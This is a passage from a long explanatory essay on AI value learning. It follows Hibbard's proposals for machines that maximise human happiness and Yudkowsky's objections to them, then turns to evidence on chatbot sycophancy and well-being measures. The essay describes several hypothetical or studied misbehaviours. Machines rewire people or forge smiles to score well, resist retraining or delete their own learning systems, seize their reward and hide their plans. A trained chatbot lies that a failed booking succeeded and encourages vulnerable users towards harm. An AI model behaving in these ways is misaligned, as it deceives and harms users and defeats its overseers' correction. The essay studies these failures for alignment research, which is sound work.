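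Letting people correct the recogniser would fix many ordinary mistakes. If it took nervous grins for joy, people would disagree and it would learn from that. In 2006 Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he now rejected hard-wired recognition, and that he would step in if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He was still not certain that such a machine would turn out badly.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. A machine that learns from agreement must first recognise agreement, and he suggested it might accept tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" He later imagined it making many things that resembled approving programmers and that would all declare hydrogen atoms to be happiness, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

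Hibbard's design partly defends against this. Agreement rewards only the process that learns to recognise happiness, so the process that acts in the world gains nothing directly from a speaker that chirps agreement. It could still gain indirectly. If the speakers trained the first process to recognise hydrogen atoms as happiness, the acting process would get almost unlimited reward.

Whether the machine would do this depends on how it judges the future. If it judges by whatever definition will apply at the time, it has a reason to steer people towards a definition that is easy to satisfy. If it judges by its present definition, it has a reason to stop the relearning altogether, as Yudkowsky argued in 2002. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a machine that currently gives high ratings to mechanical figures imitating happiness. The machine predicts that more training would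 lower those ratings and so leave the world with fewer figures. It also finds that it can remove its own learning system, and its present ratings give it no reason not to.

The phrase "currently recognized set of humans" in Hibbard's proposal causes another difficulty. The recogniser determines who counts as human, and it is rewarded when those people agree with it. It could therefore raise its reward by no longer recognising anyone who disagreed. Hibbard doesn't say what would prevent this.

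### The two arguments of *Magical Categories*

Yudkowsky made his case at length in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Only one of its two arguments is about mistakes in recognition.

The argument about mistakes begins by counting the possible concepts of "smile". A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting all of these into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, which gives 2^(2^65,536) concepts. One labelled example eliminates half of them. A million examples reduce the exponent by a million, which makes no noticeable difference to a number that large.

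A program therefore needs more than examples to learn from. It also needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Suppose the training examples are three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. A concept that includes molecular smileys fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that excludes them. People exclude the smileys because they know what they want the machine for. If they were sorting paintings instead, they would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

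Some new cases are hard for people too. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine could not learn whether ending it would be murder from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, because nobody there was in her condition and the labellers would never have had to consider it. Pearce's programme would produce many such cases. A machine couldn't tell from photographs of people today whether someone whose genes keep them permanently cheerful is doing well, and people looking at the same photographs would disagree. Hibbard accepted in 2006 that a machine could follow human consensus only where there was one.

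In his other argument, Yudkowsky assumes a perfect recogniser, which classifies every facial expression a human could make as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. Once it has advanced technology, Yudkowsky writes, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile", and start making copies.

The recogniser is correct here, since each of these is a smile by the standard Hibbard gave it. Smiles are useful evidence of happiness only because people usually smile for ordinary reasons, and the machine has supplied a different reason. Hibbard claims that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than people do, but better recognition would not solve this problem.

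Hibbard could answer that he never meant smiles alone, since he had told Powell in 2006 that people express their emotions through the whole way they live. If a machine judged whole lives, wiring up faces to smile would be a much harder way to meet its goal. Making people truly satisfied would probably be easier, and the error Hibbard later admitted concerns that case.

### The error Hibbard admitted

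In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that his machine would modify people to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. He said this was true of the 2004 and 2008 versions as well as the original. He still considered the charge about smiley faces mistaken, but called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

Powell had nearly made this point in 2006. When Hibbard said that the machine should measure well-being by long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure, Powell suggested that it might target people's "satisfaction centers" instead. Hibbard doubted that a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly would not want.

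Hibbard credited the general problem to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. Hutter discussed it in a 2005 book about AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that learns from reward. If people give AIXI its reward, it may get more by influencing them than by doing what they ask. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter asks whether AIXI would "manipulate or threaten teachers to give more reward". He lists this among other questions about such agents, most of which he considers open. Dewey argued in 2011 that a reinforcement learner will alter its environment to maximize its reward, whether or not this achieves what its designers intended. People are part of the environment, so the machine may alter them too.

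Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, another paper from 2012, put the problem in symbols. Let z′ be a possible future and d a person living in it. Write h_d(z′) for d's life in that future, and u_d(z′) for the standard by which d would judge lives there. The machine tries to raise

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′))

The future z′ appears twice, so the machine can raise this number by improving d's life or by changing d's standard.

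Suppose a violinist wants to play in an orchestra and rates her present life at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten years of excellent teaching would get her into one, and she would then rate her life at 0.8. The machine could instead operate on her brain this afternoon, after which she would stop playing and rate any life at 1. The machine would choose the operation because it leads to the higher rating. If someone described life after the operation to her this morning, she might rate it at 0.1. Hibbard proposes using this morning's rating, so that people as they are now judge the possible futures.

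Hibbard's earlier remedy, continual relearning, would have made this failure worse. After the operation the violinist is still human and will sincerely agree that she is satisfied. If the machine has operated on everyone, everyone will agree, and the human consensus that Hibbard relied on will show no problem.

### Three failures and what better recognition does for them

The dispute was confusing partly because Yudkowsky's examples covered several different failures, while Hibbard's reply about accuracy addressed only one.

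| Failure | Example | What has gone wrong | Would better recognition solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | The machine counts a molecular drawing as a happy person | It classifies an unfamiliar case differently from people | Mostly, where people agree about the case |
| Counterfeit signals | The machine wires real faces into permanent smiles | A sign of happiness appears without the happiness | Only if the recogniser looks beyond the sign and the machine can't deceive or bypass it |
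| Altered people | The machine operates on the violinist | The satisfaction is real, but the machine has replaced the standard behind it | No |

A machine could also counterfeit the reward itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares an intelligent machine to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing for the trainer. A machine that gained control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, even if it satisfied no one. Its reward would no longer depend on how well it recognised happiness. People might try to stop it or switch it off, so it would also have a reason to hide its plans and secure its own supply of electricity and spare parts.

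A different design removes the reason to forge the signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Dewey's proposal for machines that estimate what people value and use that estimate to score predicted outcomes. Such a machine doesn't try to predict how much reward it will receive, so it gains nothing from smiles it knows are forged. But even if it estimates human values correctly, it might still replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

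### What today's models change

Events have favoured Hibbard on misrecognition. Today's language models would easily distinguish a molecular smiley from a happy person, and could explain why someone might worry about a machine that confused the two. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which discusses fakes, drugs, brain damage and imaginary machines as well as ordinary smiles. Yudkowsky was right that labelled photographs don't determine the concept, but modern training uses far more than those, and the inductive biases of large models have turned out to fit human concepts well.

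Hard cases remain even with these models. People disagree about someone with electrodes in their pleasure centres, so a model can reproduce their views but has no single answer to learn.

A machine can also understand what its designers meant and have no reason to do it. Soares compares this to people using contraceptives even though they know that sex is pleasurable because it led to reproduction. Similarly, a machine might be able to explain why wired-up smiles are not happiness, but it would keep wiring them up unless its designers connected that understanding to its reward.

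Loosemore disagrees in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, arguing that a machine which meant to be friendly to humans and treated them this way would be logically incoherent, and that it would probably notice this and modify itself to be safer. His argument is more plausible for a language model, whose aims and understanding come from much the same training, than for the machine Hibbard described in 2001, which has a recogniser wired in as a source of reward. That machine can know that its designers wanted something else without contradiction, because its reward doesn't depend on what they wanted.

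The obvious way to make the connection is to use a good language model as the judge. It could read descriptions of what the machine has done and reward the machine according to how well people's lives are going. *Embedded Agency* considers something similar, a box inside the machine that works out what rewards people would want to give. This would be much better than a smile detector, but the machine would then search for whatever the judge scores highly, and a powerful search is good at finding the rare cases in which a judge is wrong. A judge that is right about nearly everything people ordinarily do may still be wrong about something a machine has designed to score well. Even a judge that never made a mistake would have to decide whether the violinist's new contentment counts, which is a question about values.

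### A formula under the same pressure

In 2003 Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's mannequin argument could be used against any definition of value tied to something observable. He meant this as a defence of his proposal, but it is also a reason to worry about formulas.

To explain why, Soares imagines possible worlds along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem to show positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. Almost all human experience lies in one small region, where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally. Hibbard's goal specifies only the number. A figure two millimetres tall is a thousandth of a person's height and needs about a billionth of the material, so a machine maximizing the number will make the figures tiny. The smallest objects that can imitate emotion have little moral worth, so average moral worth falls too. Soares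 writes in a footnote that Hibbard has since acknowledged this flaw, but Hibbard acknowledged a different one, the altering of real people.

Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who makes the general point that if a goal depends on only some of the variables a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Soares compares this to linear programming, where there is always a best solution at a corner of the space of possibilities.

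This applies to other measures as well as happiness. Suppose a machine arranges each resident's 112 waking hours a week to raise a town's well-being score, whose designers thought of work and study but forgot friends and time alone.

| Weekly score | Work | Study | Friends | Time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × work + 2 × study | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × √work + 2 × √study | 78 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × √work + 2 × √study + √friends | 72 | 32 | 8 | 0 |

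With fixed points per hour, work gets every hour. The square roots make each extra hour count for less, so the week is more balanced among the things on the list. The best split is in proportion to the squares of the weights, which is 9 to 4 to 1 in the last row. Friends get eight hours once they are added to the list. Time alone still gets none, as would anything else the designers left out.

An official using the same formula would see the problem at once and ignore the formula. Designers of a machine might add a rule for each problem they notice, but Soares thinks this approach is hopeless for a powerful machine. If the designers require real humans, the machine drugs those humans, and if they forbid drugs, it stimulates the pleasure centres directly. Each rule blocks one method, and the machine uses the nearest one still allowed. Soares also describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird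 and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to develop an oscillating circuit. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby machines. Its designers had not thought of radio, so they could not have forbidden it.

One useful protection in the HDI is that its components stop counting at their upper bounds. Iceland already scores close to the maximum of 1, so a machine could gain very little there. But a machine with no other goal would still give up every friendship in Iceland for that small gain.

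A formula's score can also be faked. UNDP calculates the HDI from records of deaths, school enrolment and income, and a machine might find it easier to falsify those records than to improve people's lives. Changing people's attitudes is less directly useful, because the HDI gives no credit for contentment, but it could still help, since docile people would put up with 78 hours of work a week. The machine has a stronger motive to change attitudes if the formula takes its weights from people's own choices and economists keep updating those weights. It could then teach people to value whatever was easiest to provide.

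### How the two measures fail

For a machine of modest power, happiness is probably the better measure. If the machine cut people off from their friends, they would be miserable and its reward would fall, even if nobody had thought to put friendship on a list. The score from the formula in the table would not change. Hibbard claimed this advantage for letting people express their own well-being, and it holds as long as the easiest way to make people happy is to give them what they care about.

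A machine that can change brains can raise happiness directly. Happiness then becomes an extreme case of Russell's problem, because the goal depends on a single variable and the machine can set everything else to any value, including what people do, whom they love and what they know about the world. A formula that lists twenty things at least protects those twenty, provided the machine can't fake them.

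The failures would also look different to the people living through them. Someone who works 78 hours a week and never sees a friend knows that something is wrong. A critic who read the formula before anyone switched the machine on could have pointed out that it left out friends. The violinist and her neighbours have no complaints after their operations, and outsiders who check only the measure would see their town as the machine's greatest success.

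Being able to complain is worth much less if complaints have no effect. Elected governments give way to complaints because they can lose office. A machine that judges everything by its current formula has reason to resist a revision, because a new formula would lead to a lower score by the old one. Yudkowsky's machine had the same reason to delete its reinforcement system. The overworked town would therefore need a way to change the formula without the machine being able to block it, and would need it before the machine became powerful enough to try.

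## What happened when software was built to raise approval or measured well-being

Companies already train software to win people's approval or to raise a score meant to measure well-being. None of this software could stop its owners from changing the measure, so we can't learn from it what a far more powerful machine would do. But we can use it to check whether a measure still tracks people's well-being once someone tries to raise the score.

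### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update that made ChatGPT more flattering had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had weakened its main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings and how much from other changes, such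 as those to the model's memory.

The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. A man who asks whether to quit his job may give a thumbs-up when told he is brave to consider it, then run out of money months later. Hibbard wanted machines to learn from long-term life satisfaction, which a thumbs-up does not measure. OpenAI moved some way towards his position after the episode, saying in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about it, that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But this means satisfaction with ChatGPT, which a person can have for years while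 being dissatisfied with their life.

### Learning whom to mislead

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot towards the replies these simulated users liked.

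In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users gave it bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The chatbot learned to encourage them because they liked being encouraged.

Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for telling them to take drugs, so the researchers made only 2% of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

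To see why, suppose 98 out of 100 users approve of sensible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that always gives sensible advice earns 98 approvals, but one that can tell the two groups apart can earn 100. Hibbard's priority for the least happy would not help, because giving the two dissatisfied users more weight would give the chatbot an even stronger incentive to tell them what they want to hear.

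This behaviour was hard to correct. Mixing in examples of safe conversations did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original.

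No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately wrote simulated users who were easy to exploit. Concurrent work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human raters and found that training on their ratings could make a model better at persuading them that its wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update later gave some evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, so the evidence for that behaviour still comes from simulations.

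### Flattering advice

Flattery was common in chatbots beyond that one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

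The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. People who got the endorsement felt about 25% more in the right afterwards and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Across the three experiments, people rated the quality of flattering replies 9–15% higher.

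In the two other experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. They trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much.

A company that trained on such ratings would get a more flattering chatbot, but it is less clear that its users would be worse off. The experiments measured what people intended to do, and an apology may benefit the other person more than the one who makes it. The critical chatbot was also not neutral, so some of the difference may come from people's reaction to criticism. Stanford University (2026) reported that the team had since found ways to reduce flattery, such as having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute", which made it more critical.

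### Ratings now and well-being later

Finding out whether people are worse off means following them for longer. Several randomised trials have now done this.

- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it warm and eager for a relationship with some people and cool and formal with others.
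- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks.
- Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 British adults one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies.
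- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took AI assistants away. They blocked access for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for either 14 days or one.

| Trial | Sign of approval | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | People found the warm chatbot more engaging than the cool one, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session and 4 in the twentieth | No difference in emotional or social health after four weeks |
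| Ibrahim and colleagues | People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot, and more understood, than after the neutral one | Lower satisfaction with real social contact (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7); no difference in mood over the three weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 76% said they had followed the chatbot's personal advice | No better off after two to three weeks than people who had talked about hobbies |
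| Zhao and colleagues | Everyone had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day | Less loneliness after 14 days without AI; no change in emotional state or broader well-being |

People rated Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbot higher than their cool one after a single session, and still did after twenty, so a company going by ratings would choose the warm one. Measures of emotional and social health would give it no reason to prefer either. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which companies typically use to train their models, overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

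Some people also grew more attached to the chatbot as they enjoyed it less. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and for 23% this sadness grew while their enjoyment fell. This resembles Pearce's distinction between wanting and liking. These users would count as successes if a machine were rewarded for how often people came back.

The lower social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is harder to interpret. People with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, and felt about as well understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Their friends may have treated them as well as before but seemed less special compared with a chatbot that always agreed. If so, the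 chatbot had changed the standard by which people judged their friendships, a mild version of what Hibbard's machine would do to the violinist. The difference in satisfaction was only about a fifth of a point, and social satisfaction was not one of the trial's main outcomes.

In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those people were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

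The study by Zhao and colleagues is relevant to another sign of approval, how much people use a product. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. While it was blocked, they saw more people in person, and some asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed. Their loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) compared with the control group's, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the block ended. However, only 442 of the 625 participants answered that last survey. The study also excluded people who valued AI too much to give it up for $40 a week.

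The trials give better evidence that approval does not track benefit than that chatbots do harm. Flattery did not lower people's mood, and a month of talking to a warm chatbot did not make them lonelier. Longer use might have larger effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, partly because users had less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and they were not randomly assigned to use the service, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to it more.

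None of these trials tested a chatbot trained to raise life satisfaction, so they are evidence against the signals that companies can easily collect, and only indirectly against Hibbard's measure. They do suggest that his measure would be hard to learn from. A company gets a rating seconds after each answer, but it would have to wait weeks or years to see a change in someone's life, and by then many other things would have affected that person.

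### An app designed around psychologists' scales

One company has instead built an app, Flourish, with a chatbot based on what psychologists think makes people flourish. The chatbot asks users how they feel and suggests activities such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app by randomly assigning 486 American students to use it or join a waiting list.

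After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster than the other group's. Their scores for flourishing, a scale that covers meaning, relationships and self-acceptance, held steady while the other group's declined slightly.

The scales combine the two options in Hibbard's choice, people's own expressed happiness and a designed formula. Students answered for themselves, but psychologists had decided what to ask and how to score the answers. The app's apparent success depended on which scales the researchers chose, because the app made no significant difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. A formula that gave those outcomes most of the weight would have shown little benefit from the app.

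The trial is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Students on the waiting list received nothing new, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any kind of attention. Two of the authors work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The chatbot did not learn by reinforcement from the students' scores, so the trial can't show whether the scales would remain good measures if it did.

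### Points for comments and anger

Facebook tried a designed formula on a much larger scale. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for our well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internal documents showed that the company was also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

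In 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used leaked documents to report in *The Wall Street Journal* how a meaningful interaction had been defined so that software could count it.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as love or anger, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment or reshare | 30 |

Facebook's formula gave a post one point for each like and 30 for each long comment, and adjusted these points according to how close the people involved were. Before that adjustment, a photograph of a newborn baby with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and a quarrel about immigration with ten long comments would earn 300. Facebook counted comments because friends write them when they talk to each other, but strangers also write them when they insult each other.

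People who wanted an audience soon adapted to the formula. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish political party had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80% negative because of the change. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse.

According to Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus in *The Washington Post* (2021), Facebook lowered the value of emoji reactions in steps, and in September 2020 cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing material but used the site as much as before.

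This case supports one argument for formulas, since staff could find the number causing trouble and change it. But it took them more than two years, and the public could not have demanded a change to the points because Facebook had kept them secret.

The points also never measured whether anyone was better off. In a study published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues measured this by paying a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the November 2018 elections, when the new ranking was in force. Those who left reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. The experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of Facebook as a whole, but it gives no sign that the formula had made the site good for the people in the study.

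### Scoring chatbots on human flourishing

Other designers have written lists of what makes a life go well and used them to grade chatbots. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents a test by Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches and other religious organisations. The test puts 1,229 questions to a language model, and other language models judge many of the answers. The tested model gets a score out of 100 for each of seven parts of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial security and faith.

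The first six areas come from Harvard researchers who study flourishing, and Gloo added faith. The best of the 28 models Gloo tested scored 72 overall, and faith was among the areas where models did worst.

Like the HDI, the test combines its parts with a geometric mean. Suppose a model scores 80 on each of six parts and 35 on faith. Its overall score is about 71, but it would be 80 if the test left out faith. A company that wanted a better score would have a strong reason to make its chatbot talk more about religion, including to people who don't want it to. But a devout user might reasonably object to a test that left faith out, so no single list is likely to suit all of a chatbot's users.

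Such a test also grades a chatbot's answers without measuring their effect on the people who read them. The personal advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial rarely broke professional safety standards, yet it helped people no more than a chat about hobbies did. A high score for good advice is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot improves people's lives.

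## Hibbard's 2012 redesign, in which people as they are now judge the future

Hibbard admitted in 2012 that it was an error to have a machine score a future by how satisfied people are in it, because the machine can raise the score by changing those people. His paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* instead proposed a machine that asks people as they are today to judge the future. The Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Yudkowsky had been Hibbard's main critic, awarded it a prize for best safety paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence.

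### A first agent that only watches

Only a very capable machine can learn what people value, and such a machine is unsafe until it has learned this. Hibbard tried to solve this problem by using two agents. The first observes people for a period its designers choose and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person. Its only action is to report the model. It also needs to see how people respond to a machine, so many separate, less capable agents talk to people for it. In the fuller version that Hibbard (2015) gives in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, each of these agents talks to only one person, so none learns enough about society to manipulate it.

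The first agent looks for the computer program that best explains the record of its observations. It scores each program by multiplying the probability the program gives to the record by 4 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. To score higher than a program ten bits shorter, a program must make the record about a million times more probable. Hibbard proves that this agent has no reason to distort its report, because the record is complete before the agent starts computing and the agent never predicts what people will do with the result.

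The agents that talk to people are a weaker part of the design. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model temporarily shifted people's reported priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, even though the model didn't name any values or argue for a side. Months of conversation might shift them more, and the first agent would then record values that the project had helped to form.

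### Interviewing a modelled person

The second agent acts in the world, and it judges a possible future by interviewing the modelled people. As before, z′ is a possible future, h_d(z′) is person d's life in it, and u_d(z′) is the standard by which d would judge lives there. Hibbard first considers asking the person living in that future to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1. The model involves chance, so the same question can lead to different conversations. Write c for a conversation, P(c | z′) for the probability that it follows from z′, and w(c) for the rating given at its end. In simplified notation, his equation 9 is

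u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(c | z′) w(c) / Σ P(c | z′)

where Σ means adding up over every conversation that produces a rating within a time limit. Suppose the person answers 0.6 with probability 50% and 0.8 with probability 30%, and otherwise gives no answer. The estimate is (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.675.

Equation 9 still contains the error, because the machine can change the person who answers. Equation 10 replaces that person with the same person in the present, z₀:

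u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(c | z₀) w(c) / Σ P(c | z₀)

The life being judged is still the one in z′. Hibbard wanted the machine to run two copies of its model, one stopped at the present and the other at the end of the possible future. The modelled person in the first copy explores the second through interactive sights and sounds, then rates it.

The machine can't be certain about the present either. Its record, h₀, may fit several present states, so equation 11 averages over them, using the probabilities given by the best program, q₀:

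u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z₀ | h₀, q₀) u_d(z₀)(h_d(z′))

Suppose there is a 75% chance that a woman enjoys living alone and would rate a solitary future at 0.8, and a 25% chance that she merely puts up with it and would rate it at 0.4. Her rating counts as 0.7.

### Two ways to judge the same operation

Suppose Ines teaches at a village school. The machine could help her live an ordinary good life, or it could operate on her brain so that she is delighted to sit in an empty room.

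| Possible future | Rating by Ines as she would be in that future | Rating by Ines today |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered life | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary good life | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Under equation 9, the machine operates on Ines's brain because 0.95 is higher than 0.7, but under equation 10 it compares 0.2 with 0.7 and does not operate. Making the altered Ines more enthusiastic would not change this decision, because equation 10 does not use her rating.

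The redesign also helps in cases that don't involve surgery. A machine rewarded for happiness would tell the man whose mother died of Huntington's disease that he was healthy, whatever his test showed. Under the redesign, the man as he is now judges the future, so he can give a low rating to one in which he is cheerful because of a lie. But he might not notice the lie, because the design shows people only a short interval at the end of each possible future, and in that interval he might just be eating breakfast in a good mood.

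### Combining the ratings

Equation 12 turns everyone's ratings into one score for the future z′:

u₀(z′) = Σ f(u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′))) / |D₀|

D₀ is a list of everyone alive when the second agent starts, |D₀| is the number of people on it, and f is a curve that adjusts each rating. Without f, the score would be the average rating.

Hibbard fixes the list of people at the start so that the machine can't improve its score by creating people who are easy to please. Suppose two people rate their future at 0.5, and the machine could add eight others who rate everything at 1. An average over all ten would be 0.9. With the fixed list, the average stays at 0.5 unless the first two like having the others around. A child born after the list is fixed counts only as far as people on the list care about the child. For children already alive, Hibbard would have parents or guardians give the ratings.

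The curve f always rises, but less and less steeply, so raising a low rating adds more than raising a high one by the same amount. One such curve is f(x) = x/(x + 0.1). With this curve, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.083 and a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 adds only 0.025, so the machine would help the less satisfied person. With a gentler curve, x(3 − x)/2, the same rises add 0.125 and 0.140, so the machine would help the more satisfied person. Hibbard didn't choose a particular curve. In his book he compares f to progressive taxation and prefers it to his earlier rule of maximising the lowest score, partly because even the most progressive societies don't help only the worst off.

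In terms of Hibbard's original choice, the redesign is a designed formula whose inputs are people's own judgements. Ines herself weighs her pupils against her salary when she rates a whole future, but the designer decides how to combine her rating with other people's, how heavily to discount later years, and how to present the futures to her. The ratings are also no longer expressions of happiness, since she can mark a happy future down for any reason.

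Hibbard compares the process to a democratic vote, but the machine would predict each person's ratings instead of collecting them, because it has far too many futures to compare. If it predicts someone's rating wrongly, that person can't correct it before the machine acts on it.

### Outvoted people and small risks

People's present values may be unjust. Hibbard acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery lasted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution. He replies that the general population is arguably more trustworthy than a set of rules interpreted by a few judges, and that the curve gives minorities some protection.

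That protection can be weak. In the earlier example, oppressing one person in a hundred lowers that person's score from 7 to 1 and raises everyone else's to 8. With the curve x/(x + 0.1), the other 99 gain a total of 1.375 and the victim loses 0.375, so the machine would still oppress that person. It would refrain only if enough of the 99 disliked the oppression and rated that future lower.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed the problem in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a few months before the conference. Hibbard suggested "semantic surgery", which would remove wishes to destroy or subjugate other groups from the values the machine uses, without changing the people who have those wishes. Hibbard's 2012 paper doesn't include this step. Anyone carrying it out would need a way to tell a hateful wish from an unpopular one.

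The redesign may do better with adaptive preferences. The woman who told Turn2us she had once thought domestic abuse was normal might have rated her life quite highly at the time. But if she had explored a future without the abuse before rating it, she might have seen what was wrong with her own life.

Hibbard was most confident that his machine would not cause human extinction as a side effect of some other aim. He argued that "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction". Muehlhauser had objected to an earlier version of this claim, saying that most people think some fates are worse than death and that many think a painless end to humanity would be better than the status quo. Hibbard added the word "nearly" because he accepted that people under duress may prefer death. He answered the second objection by saying that natural selection has made people want to survive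 and reproduce.

The 0 to 1 scale is a bigger problem, because it limits how much extinction can count against a plan. With the same curve as before, the machine would accept a 0.5% chance of extinction to raise everyone's rating from 0.85 to 0.9, because the safe plan scores 0.895 and the risky one scores 0.995 × 0.9 = 0.8955. Most people would surely refuse that gamble, but the machine asks them only about outcomes, so the calculation leaves out their caution about risk.

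### One person, one vote

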